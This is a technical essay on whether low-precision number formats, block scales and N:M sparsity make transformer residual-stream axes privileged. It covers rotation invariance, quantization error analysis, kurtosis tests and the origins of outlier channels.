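# Low-precision number formats, per-channel scales and N:M sparsity as sources of privileged coordinates

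## What would it mean for a number format to favour particular coordinates?

Low-precision number formats store a neural network's numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of the traditional 32. They save memory and let a chip do more arithmetic per second, but reduce accuracy somewhat. They may also matter for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network has learned by examining its internal numbers. A chip rounds a vector to a coarse format one entry at a time, so the result depends on the choice of axes. A network trained under such rounding might arrange what it learns around individual entries. Per-channel scales and N:M sparsity, two other techniques for making networks run more efficiently, also act entry by entry and could have the same effect.

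### Features and axes

A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activation vector. Each position in the list is a coordinate, which engineers often call a channel. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a noun being plural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activation vectors. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature whose direction lies along a coordinate axis is carried by a single entry, while one whose direction is at an angle to all the axes is spread across every entry.

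A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps its main activation vector in a residual stream. The stream begins as the embedding of a token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Some layers apply an activation function separately to each entry of an internal vector, which gives that vector's axes a special role. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes a privileged basis. More generally, a basis is privileged when architecture, arithmetic or training treats its axes differently from other directions, so that features may align with them.

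No activation function acts directly on the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it only through matrices, which can mix coordinates in any way, so in theory its coordinates should be arbitrary.

### The rotation argument

To see the reason for that expectation, let *h* be the stream, a column of *d* numbers, and let *R* be a rotation, a *d* × *d* matrix that preserves lengths and angles and whose inverse is its transpose *R*ᵀ. If we multiply the embedding matrix by *R*, the stream starts out as *Rh* instead of *h*.

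Before a layer reads the stream, the transformer normalizes it. The common operation RMSNorm divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and multiplies by a gain α:

RMSNorm(*h*) = α *h* / √((*h*₁² + … + *h*_d²) / *d*)

The denominator depends only on the length of *h*, which *R* does not change. So RMSNorm(*Rh*) = *R* · RMSNorm(*h*), as long as α is a single number.

Now we replace every matrix *W* that reads from the stream with *WR*ᵀ. Its input is *R* · RMSNorm(*h*), so its output is *WR*ᵀ*R* · RMSNorm(*h*) = *W* · RMSNorm(*h*), the same as before. Everything inside the layer, including the activation function, is therefore unchanged. We also multiply every matrix that writes to the stream, and its bias if it has one, by *R* on the left. The layer then adds *Rz* instead of *z*, and the stream becomes *Rh* + *Rz* = *R*(*h* + *z*). The same steps carry the rotation through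 every later layer, until the last reading matrix, which produces the predictions, cancels it.

The two networks compute the same function in different coordinates. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this as a theorem and applies it by rotating trained models onto their principal components, then deleting the least important rows and columns of the weight matrices. In exact arithmetic, therefore, nothing about the function can explain why features would align with the stream's native axes. If they do, the cause must lie in the rounding, the training procedure, or some part of the architecture that the argument idealizes.

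Normalization is the obvious candidate for the last of these. Many models learn a separate gain for each coordinate, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that a diagonal matrix of gains commutes with every rotation only if all the gains are equal. An engineer can fold the gains into the next reading matrices after training, and the argument then holds, but during training each gain still acts on its own coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. This direction is not a coordinate axis. To rule out both effects, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with no mean subtraction and a single gain.

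### How the formats round

A floating-point number has a sign bit, an exponent field that selects a power of two, and a mantissa field that places the number between that power and the next. With *M* mantissa bits the value is

± 2^(*e* − bias) × (1 + *m*/2^*M*)

where *e* and *m* are the two fields read as whole numbers and the bias is a constant of the format. When *e* is zero the formula changes to ± 2^(1 − bias) × *m*/2^*M*, which makes room for zero itself and some very small values. Names such as E4M3 give the widths of the exponent and mantissa fields.

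The 4-bit format E2M1 has only eight magnitudes, each with either sign. Its exponent bias is 1, so *e* = 0 yields 0 and 0.5, *e* = 1 yields 1 and 1.5, *e* = 2 yields 2 and 3, and *e* = 3 yields 4 and 6. The gap between neighbouring magnitudes widens from 0.5 to 2.

| Format | Bits per value | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest magnitude | Block size | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | – | none |
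| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | – | none |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | – | none |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | – | in software, often one per tensor |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | – | in software, often one per tensor |
| FP4 E2M1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 (after 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4) | – | none of its own |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 2 | 1 | 6 × scale | 32 | a power of two (E8M0) |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 × scale | 16 | E4M3 per block, plus one FP32 scale per tensor |

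The narrow formats need scale factors because they cover a limited range of values. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, rescaled a whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) so that its largest entry fell near the top of FP8's range. One scale per tensor is too coarse for 4 bits, so the block-scaled formats give each short run of neighbouring values its own scale.

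*Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the conversion for the MX family, of which MXFP4 is the narrowest member. For MXFP4, the conversion takes the largest magnitude in the block, rounds its base-2 logarithm down, and subtracts 2, because the largest power of two in E2M1 is 4, or 2². The scale is two raised to the resulting power. Each value is then divided by the scale and rounded, with magnitudes above 6 clipped to 6. If the largest entry is 24, the scale is 4 and every entry in the block with a magnitude below 1 rounds to zero, so whether a small entry becomes zero depends on which other entries share its block.

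NVIDIA's NVFP4 format halves the block size and uses a finer scale, so the largest entry in each block is close to 6 after scaling. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company used this format to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, keeping about a sixth of the linear layers in higher precision. The model scored 62.58% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for an FP8 run. 4-bit training is therefore a workable method, which makes its effect on features a practical question.

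These recipes keep the residual stream itself in more than 4 bits. In the compute flow of Rouhani and colleagues, normalization and the additions to the stream stay in BF16 or FP32, and only the inputs to matrix multiplications are rounded to the narrow format. The rounding therefore applies to a copy of the stream as it enters a layer and to the weights that multiply it. The blocks of values that share a scale usually run along the dimension over which the multiplication sums. For a matrix that reads from the stream, that dimension is the stream's coordinates, so the first 32 share one MXFP4 scale and the next 32 share another.

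Per-channel scaling gives each row or column of a matrix its own scale, instead of using one scale for the whole matrix. Micikevicius and colleagues used per-channel scales for weights and per-tensor scales for activations when they converted 16-bit models to 8 bits.

N:M sparsity allows at most N of every M consecutive weights to be nonzero. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) introduced the 2:4 version in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, together with hardware that skips the zeros to make matrix multiplication up to twice as fast. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the groups of four also run along the summed dimension.

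### Three claims that are easy to run together

"This format privileges the coordinates" could mean any of the following:

1. The operation does not commute with rotation.
2. The error it causes depends on the axes.
3. Training under it moves features onto the axes.

A number format favours particular coordinates in an algebraic sense when rounding does not commute with rotation. FP4 represents the vector (6, 0) exactly, so rounding it and then rotating it by 45 degrees gives roughly (4.24, 4.24). Rotating first and then rounding gives (4, 4), a shorter vector. With one scale for the whole vector, rounding still commutes with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Block scales and 2:4 sparsity remove part of this symmetry, because moving a coordinate from one group to another can change how its neighbours are rounded or pruned.

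Rounding to an evenly spaced grid does not commute with rotation, but that alone does not show that the size of the error depends on the axes. If the step Δ is very fine compared with the data, the mean squared error is about Δ²/12 per coordinate whichever axes one picks. At 4 bits, the choice of axes clearly matters. *DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) compared LLaMA models rotated with random rotations and with randomized Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. In exact arithmetic, both versions compute the original function. With weights, activations and attention cache at 4 bits, LLaMA2-7B reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 7.96 with the random rotation and 6.27 with the Hadamard one.

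Neither result establishes the claim about training. Even if some axes do produce less error than others, the difference must affect the training loss enough to steer the weights despite the noise of ordinary gradient steps. Rounding to BF16 changes an ordinary value by at most about 0.4%, which may be too little to have that effect.

Worse for the claim, the pressure may point away from the axes. A feature that lies on one axis makes one entry large. In a block-scaled format the large entry raises the scale and wipes out its small neighbours. Xiang and Zhang found that both kinds of rotation, which spread large entries over many coordinates, lowered the 4-bit error for most tokens. A network that adapted to that error would move its features off the axes. (The direction is not uniform: for the rare tokens with a few enormous activations, random rotation raised the error.)

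Other pressures can also keep features off the axes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so not every feature can have its own axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that features often fail to align with the basis even where it is privileged. The paper's main example of something that privileges a basis is the activation function, which acts on every entry at full strength. If that often fails to align features with the axes, there is less reason to expect a small rounding error to do so.

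A format could therefore satisfy the first two claims and only add basis-dependent noise, which is error whose size or direction depends on the axes, without changing the directions of the learned features. The word "shaping" is best reserved for a change in the directions the network uses. Showing such a change requires a comparison with a similar network trained without the operation.

### Kurtosis as a test

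Testing for shaping requires some way of telling whether the axes are special. The usual measure is kurtosis, which reflects how far the spread of a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For the entries *hᵢ* of one activation vector, with mean μ, it is

average of (*hᵢ* − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (*hᵢ* − μ)²]²

A Gaussian distribution scores 3. Excess kurtosis subtracts this 3, so that a Gaussian scores zero.

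Elhage and colleagues (2023) justified the test by considering features in random directions. One can generate a random direction in *d* dimensions by drawing *d* independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the result to unit length. A feature in a random direction therefore spreads over the coordinates like a Gaussian sample, with about 1/√*d* of its length in each. Sums of independent Gaussians are also Gaussian, so the same holds when more such features are added. If the basis is arbitrary, excess kurtosis averaged over many tokens should therefore be near zero, as it is for a Gaussian.

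In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the width of the trained model, a lone feature on one axis gives an excess kurtosis of about 1,275. Rotating that vector to a random direction brings the expected excess kurtosis within 0.01 of zero. The trained model's activations also had very heavy tails in the native basis, and after a fixed random rotation their raw kurtosis was almost exactly 3, which is an excess of almost zero.

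Heavy tails show that the axes are special, but an excess kurtosis near zero does not show that they are arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues (2023) point out, features could align with the axes and have Gaussian strengths. Alignment could also be hidden if each coordinate carries many features at once, because their sum tends towards a Gaussian even when each feature affects only a few coordinates. A vector whose entries are all equally large, half positive and half negative, has an excess kurtosis of −2. Training with block scales might conceivably push activations towards this pattern, since block scales penalize large entries, and a search for heavy tails alone would miss it.

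Very few coordinates can produce a high excess kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian and one more is fixed at 20 times their typical size, excess kurtosis rises to roughly 71. That is about the size ratio Tim Dettmers reported for outlier channels in transformers. The other 1,279 coordinates could still hold their features in arbitrary directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used two measures that depend less on sheer size. In the first they fitted a linear readout from the residual stream to a linguistic label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, after putting all coordinates on the same scale. They then took the kurtosis of the readout's weights, which shows whether a few coordinates carry the feature. In all 12 models it was higher in the native basis than under random rotations.

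De Varda and colleagues also matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap but positive in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they found did far better than the native axes, so most of the structure is not aligned with them. These results don't identify a cause, but de Varda and colleagues suggest that one source may be the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately.

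*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports an apparently contrary result. It compared independently trained copies of the same architecture, using models no larger than the small Pythia-70m. The rotation that best maps one copy's residual stream onto another's looked uniformly random. Its distance from the identity matrix was within 0.1% of the expected value, √(2*d*), and its eigenvalues had the expected distribution.

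If two networks each had every feature exactly on an axis, the map between them would be a random reordering of the coordinates, because nothing fixes which axis gets which feature. Its distance from the identity and its eigenvalues would look much like those of a random rotation. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, the distance from the identity to a reordering that leaves one coordinate in place is within 0.1% of √(2*d*), and the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are spread almost evenly round the unit circle. The matching procedure of de Varda and colleagues pairs coordinates whatever their positions, so it can detect a weak preference for the axes that these two statistics would miss.

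## How does rounding error depend on the choice of axes?

Rounding does not commute with most rotations. The few changes of basis that do commute with it depend on the format and show which coordinates the format treats alike. How much the others matter depends on the size and direction of the rounding error.

### Symmetries of rounding

A quantizer is the procedure that turns a vector into its rounded version. The simplest kind divides every entry by one fixed scale and rounds the result to the nearest point of a grid that is symmetric about zero. This quantizer commutes with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, because it applies the same symmetric rule to every entry.

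A rotation commutes with rounding only if it reorders the axes, flips their signs, or does both. The vectors that round to zero have every entry within half a step of zero, so they fill a cube centred on the origin, with its faces perpendicular to the axes. A rotation that commutes with rounding must map this cube onto itself, because a vector that rounds to zero must still round to zero after the rotation. Only reorderings and sign flips of the axes do this. Rotations in 4,096 dimensions have about 8.4 million free parameters, but only a finite number of these rotations commute with rounding.

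The answer is the same when the quantizer computes the scale from the vector's own largest entry. If a vector's first entry is large and the rest are tiny, the quantizer keeps the first entry exactly and sets the others to zero, which projects the vector onto the first axis. If a rotation commutes with the quantizer, the quantizer must also project vectors near the rotated axis onto that axis. When the rotated axis has several nonzero entries, this projection depends on the vector's entries in all those positions, but the quantizer scales its output by the largest entry alone. The two can agree only if the rotated axis is a coordinate axis.

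Block-scaled formats have fewer symmetries. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 Training*, write the rounding of one block *x* as

*f*(*x*) = *Q*(*s* · *x*) / *s*

where *Q* rounds each entry separately and *s* is a factor that usually depends on the largest magnitude in the block. Reordering the entries of a block leaves *s* alone, and so does flipping their signs. Swapping two whole blocks is also harmless, but moving a single coordinate into another block is not. For *d* coordinates in blocks of *B*, the number of symmetries falls from 2^*d* · *d*! to 2^*d* · (*B*!)^(*d*/*B*) · (*d*/*B*)!. With four coordinates in two blocks of two, that is a drop from 384 to 128.

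Rounding error depends on the choice of axes, so engineers can reduce it by changing a trained model's coordinates before rounding. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 methods for doing this, including a family that only reorders the coordinates. If reordering puts the large coordinates in the same few blocks, fewer small ones have to share a coarse scale with them.

Floating-point rounding has an extra symmetry when there is no shared scale and the exponent stays within range. Multiplying a coordinate by a power of two changes its exponent but not its mantissa, so rounding before or after the multiplication gives the same result. Rounding to whole numbers lacks this symmetry, since 0.4 rounds to 0 but twice 0.4 rounds to 1. The multiplication is not a rotation, because it stretches the vector. Because of this symmetry, a floating-point format has the same relative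 accuracy for a coordinate that is typically 64 times larger than its neighbours as for the neighbours themselves. In MXFP4, the entries in a block share a scale, so only the whole block can be rescaled in this way.

### Evenly spaced values

INT8, the usual 8-bit integer format, stores each entry as a whole number from −127 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale, so the values it can represent are evenly spaced. Let *D* be the gap between neighbouring values. Rounding moves an entry by at most *D*/2 in either direction. If the gap is small compared with the spread of the data, the error is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, and its variance is

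(1/*D*) ∫ *e*² d*e* = *D*²/12, with *e* running from −*D*/2 to *D*/2.

Rounding error is a fixed function of the entry, so it isn't random. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) acknowledges this and shows that treating it as random still predicts the error of real matrix multiplications well.

The model also treats errors in different coordinates as uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix of the error is *D*²/12 times the identity matrix (a per-channel scale would give each coordinate its own *D*). A rotation *R* turns a covariance matrix *C* into *RCR*ᵀ, which leaves a multiple of the identity unchanged, so for a given gap the error has no preferred direction.

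The axes matter because they determine the gap. To fit the largest magnitude *x*_max into the available range, software sets *D* = *x*_max/127. The total squared error over *d* coordinates is then about

*d* · *x*_max² / (12 · 127²)

A rotation preserves the length of the vector but can greatly change its largest entry. The crest factor, as Jokar's survey calls it, is the ratio of the largest magnitude to the root-mean-square of the entries. It equals 1 if all the magnitudes are the same and √*d* if only one of the *d* entries is nonzero. Doubling the crest factor quadruples the squared error, which reduces accuracy about as much as removing one bit.

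A random rotation makes almost any vector look like a Gaussian sample, whose largest entry is only moderately larger than the rest. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy prove that the square of the crest factor is then at most 2 ln *d* on average, provided *d* is at least 27. For 4,096 coordinates, this gives a crest factor of roughly 4, compared with a possible maximum of 64. The guarantee depends on the rotation being random. They cite a theorem that every deterministic scheme has some inputs on which its error grows in proportion to the dimension, so no fixed set of axes is good for every vector.

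The formula *D*²/12 fails when most entries are smaller than half a gap. Those entries round to zero, so each one's error equals its own value. A vector that lies exactly on an axis, for example, has the highest possible crest factor but no rounding error.

### Floating-point values

In floating point the gap grows with the number. Write the magnitude of an entry as |*x*| = 2^*E* · *s*, where the significand *s* lies between 1 and 2. With *M* mantissa bits, neighbouring values near *x* are 2^*E*/2^*M* apart. Putting this gap in place of *D* gives an error variance of

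2^(2*E*) · 2^(−2*M*) / 12 = *x*² · (1/*s*²) · 2^(−2*M*) / 12

The remaining unknown is *s*. If the data spread over several powers of two, log₂ *s* is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/*s*² is

∫ 2^(−2*u*) d*u* = 3/(8 ln 2) ≈ 0.541, with *u* running from 0 to 1.

The error variance is therefore *c* · *x*², with *c* ≈ 0.045 · 2^(−2*M*), and the typical relative error is √*c*. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy derive the same constant, which closely predicts the error of 8-bit products even for Gaussian vectors with only 32 entries.

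| Format | Mantissa bits | Typical relative error | Largest value ÷ smallest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 10 | 0.02% | about 10⁹ |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.17% | about 3 × 10⁷⁶ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 3 | 2.7% | 28,672 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 2 | 5.3% | about 9 × 10⁸ |
| FP4 E2M1 | 1 | 11% | 6 |

The covariance matrix is now diagonal, with entries *c* · *xᵢ*² that sum to *c* · ‖*x*‖². A rotation preserves ‖*x*‖, so it hardly changes the total error, but it changes how the error is distributed across directions. In the native basis, most of the error lies along the large coordinates. After a random rotation, all coordinates are of similar size, so the error spreads almost evenly over every direction.

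That difference affects the next layer's output. When a row of weights *w* multiplies the vector, the error in the product has variance *c* · Σ *wᵢ*²*xᵢ*², or about *c* · ‖*w*‖²‖*x*‖²/*d* after a random rotation. If the weights on the large coordinates are small, the native basis gives less error. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy found this pattern in a layer of Llama-3-8B. According to Jokar, a random Hadamard rotation improved INT8 there by the equivalent of 1.6 bits and made FP8 worse by about 0.2 bits.

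The last column of the table shows where the formula breaks down. A format uses subnormal numbers below its smallest normal value. These are evenly spaced, so the relative error grows as the values shrink. In E4M3 this affects only entries more than 28,672 times smaller than the maximum, but in E2M1 it starts at a sixth of the maximum. The first five magnitudes of E2M1, from 0 to 2, are evenly spaced, so it behaves like a floating-point format only in the upper two-thirds of its range. An outlier in an FP4 block can therefore do the same kind of damage as one in an integer format.

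### A worked example

A vector of 4,096 coordinates, with one entry equal to 60 and the others drawn from a standard Gaussian, has a squared length of about 3,600 + 4,095 = 7,695.

Under INT8 with a single scale, the gap is 60/127, or about 0.47. Each ordinary coordinate has an error variance of 0.0186, and the total squared error is about 76. After a random rotation, every entry behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1.37. The largest of the 4,096 entries is typically near 5.2, which reduces the gap to 0.041 and the total squared error to a little over 0.5. The rotation therefore reduces the total squared error by a factor of more than 100 with the same number of bits.

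For E4M3, *c* is about 0.0007 and the formula gives a total error of 5.4 in either basis, averaged over the outlier's possible positions between two representable values. But E4M3 represents 60 exactly, as 32 × 1.875, and scaling the largest entry to the top of the range would also make it exact. The outlier then has no error, and the total in the native basis is only 2.9. Rotation gives a slightly worse result in that case, because it replaces one exact large entry with thousands of inexact ones.

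In the 4-bit format NVFP4, the outlier shares a block, and therefore a scale, with 15 neighbours. The scale is 60/6 = 10, so the outlier is represented exactly, but the smallest nonzero magnitude is 5 and any value with magnitude below 2.5 rounds to zero. Only about 1% of Gaussian values are larger than that, so all 15 neighbours usually round to zero. The block's squared error is then about 14, nearly all of the neighbours' squared length.

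MXFP4 puts the outlier in a block with 31 neighbours and a scale of 2³ = 8. Neighbours below 2 round to zero, and the one or two that remain round to 4. The outlier divided by the scale is 7.5, which the format clips to 6, so it stores 48 instead of 60. This clipping accounts for 144 of the total squared error of about 171.

Now suppose an engineer applies a Hadamard rotation with random signs to the outlier's block alone. In NVFP4, the rotation spreads the outlier over 16 entries of magnitude 15, give or take about 1. E2M1's two largest values are 4 and 6, which here represent roughly 11 and 17, so most entries have a large rounding error. The block's error rises from 14 to about 50. In MXFP4, the 32 entries have magnitudes near 10.6, the nearest available values are 8 and 12, and the block's error falls from 171 to about 52.

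| Format | Coordinates counted | Rotation | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, one scale | all 4,096 | random, whole vector | 76 | 0.6 |
| FP8 E4M3, one scale | all 4,096 | random, whole vector | 5.4 (2.9 if the outlier is exact) | 5.4 |
| NVFP4 | the outlier's 16 | Hadamard, within the block | 14 | 50 |
| MXFP4 | the outlier's 32 | Hadamard, within the block | 171 | 52 |

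The improvement in MXFP4 comes entirely from the outlier. Its neighbours, which were mostly rounded to zero before the rotation, are represented no more accurately after it, because the error in each direction is now about 1.6, more than the variance of the Gaussian numbers.

### What rotation does to trained models

Engineers also rotate trained models to reduce rounding error. The rotation does not change the function the model computes in exact arithmetic, so any difference in accuracy must come from rounding. The experiments therefore measure how sensitive a trained model is to the choice of axes, not how training arranged its features.

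Changing the axes most clearly reduces rounding error in integer formats that use one scale for many coordinates. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) describes a chip that runs the 60-million-parameter translation model t5-small entirely in INT8, with one scale per tensor. Unlike the 4-bit training recipes, this design rounds the residual stream. In a middle layer of the encoder, the largest channel reached about 9,531, while the median channel peaked at 72. The gap between neighbouring INT8 values was therefore about 75, more than the peak of a typical channel, and the model produced gibberish.

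Shashank then folded a randomized Hadamard rotation into the weights. The signal-to-noise ratio of the residual stream rose from about 24 to about 36 decibels at every encoder layer, so the squared error fell by a factor of more than ten. The model translated properly again, and its output matched the full-precision model's word for word on five of ten test sentences. The unrotated model had produced gibberish despite its 24-decibel ratio because a few huge channels supplied most of the signal, while the error affected all the others.

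The gap that Xiang and Zhang found between random and Hadamard rotations at 4 bits came from fewer than one token in a thousand. When they kept those tokens in 16 bits and rounded everything else to 4, both rotations gave LLaMA2-7B the same perplexity of 6.17. With 8-bit activations there was no gap. The rare tokens have activation vectors with nearly all their length in a few enormous entries and the other entries close to zero. Such a vector is close to an axis, where rounding causes little error, so a random rotation is more likely to increase the error than to reduce it.

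Rotation helps less when the elements are floating-point numbers instead of integers. Jokar rounded 12,288 groups of 128 activations from a small Llama-style model to 4 bits, using an exact scale for each group. A Hadamard rotation raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 13.1 to 19.3 decibels for integers, but only from 16.6 to 19.4 for FP4. FP4 was more accurate before rotation because its uneven spacing suits data with many small values and a few large ones.

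In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the elements from that of the scales. Alongside MXFP4 and NVFP4, they tested two invented formats, MXINT4 and NVINT4, which keep the same block scales but use 4-bit integers as elements. They rounded the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the nearest value each format allows, with and without a Hadamard rotation on short runs of coordinates. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks as a percentage of the 16-bit model's score.

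| Format | Elements | Block scale | No rotation | Short Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT4 | integer | power of two, 32 values | 79.9 | 84.0 |
| MXFP4 | floating point | power of two, 32 values | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| NVINT4 | integer | E4M3, 16 values | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| NVFP4 | floating point | E4M3, 16 values | 94.7 | 93.8 |

Rotation helped most in formats with integer elements and coarse scales. In NVFP4, which has neither, it reduced average accuracy by 0.7 points, a small loss given that repeated runs varied by about 0.3. The direction of the change agrees with the worked example, and Egiazarian and colleagues had predicted a loss on theoretical grounds.

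Their argument starts from the fact that FP4 rounds values to zero when their magnitude is below 1/24 of the largest in the block. They model native weights and activations with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and rotated ones with a Gaussian. As a block grows, its largest entry grows too, so more of the others round to zero. For large blocks of *G* values, the share of the squared length in entries that do not round to zero shrinks roughly like *G*^(−1/24) for the Laplace distribution but only like *G*^(−1/576) for the Gaussian, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors favour the Laplace distribution in small blocks, so native coordinates should be more accurate there and rotated ones in large blocks. Numerical tests on real weights and activations showed this crossover.

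Rotating across blocks is riskier than rotating within them. When Egiazarian and colleagues used QuaRot, a method that applies Hadamard rotations across the whole residual stream, MXFP4 kept 79.7% of the original score, compared with 87.8% without rotation. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports the same failure in other models. A global rotation raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 7.08 to 13.09, but that of Mistral 7B only from 6.56 to 6.65.

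The same paper also tested rotations together with GPTQ, a rounding method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for errors in those it has already rounded. On LLaMA-3 8B, GPTQ gave a perplexity of 7.68 both without a rotation and with a global one. Confining the rotation to blocks of 32 lowered perplexity to 7.14, compared with 6.14 for the 16-bit model. The best rotation size tested was 32, the number of values that share a scale.

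*Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* attributes the harm from global rotation to the large number of ordinary blocks, those without outliers. Without rotation, an outlier makes rounding coarser only in its own block. A global rotation spreads the outlier's magnitude over all blocks, which raises the scales of the ordinary ones and makes their rounding coarser. In a sample of activations from LLaMA-3 8B, the rotation removed nearly all values above 3, which had made up about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. The largest entry increased substantially in more than 70% of ordinary blocks.

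This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Jokar points out that a global rotation and a block-confined one have the same lowest possible error in theory, and that nobody has computed whether the block maxima account for the difference in these models. The worked example gives another reason for doubt. By the relative-error formula, which is only a rough guide at 4 bits, a global rotation would roughly halve MXFP4's total error there, mainly by preventing the outlier from being clipped. Total squared error may be a poor guide to a real model's accuracy, because a real model has many outliers of different sizes and some errors affect its predictions more than others.

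Even the signs in the Hadamard matrix can matter. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) used a fixed 16-wide transform because random signs made training less stable. Other methods fit the rotation to the data. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) optimizes one rotation for the whole model and separate scaling factors for each layer to minimize the rounding error of activations on sample texts. The choice of samples mattered for models that write out their reasoning. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a few channels varied far more than the others at the start of an answer, but this pattern had weakened considerably by the 400th token. The best axes for rounding can therefore change within a single answer.

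## Did floating-point rounding create the outlier channels found in transformers?

Rotation helps coarse integer formats because a few channels in trained transformers have far larger values than the rest. Researchers found these outlier channels in models trained with 16- and 32-bit floating point. Rounding errors are small in those formats, but rounding was still one of the early explanations for the outliers. Experiments that tested this explanation pointed instead to Adam, the optimizer used in most transformer training.

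### The discovery

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered the outliers while trying to run large models with 8-bit integers. With one scale per tensor, rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than that of a 6.7-billion-parameter model rounded the same way. A few channels caused this increase, with values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 values of magnitude 6 or more across all layers, concentrated in the same six channels.

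A channel counted as an outlier if it reached magnitude 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. The share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100% as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. The growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, with more outliers in models with lower perplexity. The pattern appeared in models from three different training frameworks, which makes a software bug unlikely.

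The models also depended on these channels. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Their solution was to multiply the outlier channels in 16 bits and everything else in 8, which brought the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity back to 12.45.

None of this explains why the outliers align with coordinate axes. A network might well need very large activations along one direction in its residual stream, but by the rotation argument that could be any direction.

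### The rounding hypothesis

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* listed numerical instability as one possible source of the outliers, alongside an interaction between Adam and the normalization layers. Elhage and colleagues credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with a more specific hypothesis about rounding. Floating-point addition loses precision when one number is much larger than the other, so a network might perform better with large and small features in separate coordinates.

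If one coordinate of the stream holds 60 and a layer adds 0.1 to it, the sum rounds back to 60 because BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. If the coordinate is near zero instead, BF16 keeps the 0.1 to within about 0.4%.

The advantage of separate axes is smaller than this example suggests, because the alternative is to spread both features over many coordinates. If a feature of length 60 and another of length 0.1 each lie in a random direction of a 1,280-dimensional stream, the relative-error formula gives a BF16 rounding error of roughly 0.003 along the small feature's direction, or 3% of its size. A layer that reads the small feature combines all 1,280 coordinates, so most of the rounding errors cancel. Giving each feature its own axis would reduce the typical error to about 0.17%.

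A network trained in BF16 could therefore gain a little accuracy by sorting its features by size. In FP32 both errors are 65,536 times smaller, so the gain is negligible.

### Rotating the network

To test whether rounding mattered in practice, Elhage and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them exceeded magnitude 6 at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This is more than the six or seven channels Dettmers and colleagues found, partly because a single value above 6 was enough for a coordinate to be counted.

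Replacing the normalization with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. The model learned just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

With that change, only rounding could make a rotated copy of the trained network perform differently. Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. On average, the loss rose slightly from its baseline of about 3.02, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. In the INT8 translation model, by contrast, rotation stopped the output from being gibberish. The error formulas for floating-point and integer rounding predict this difference.

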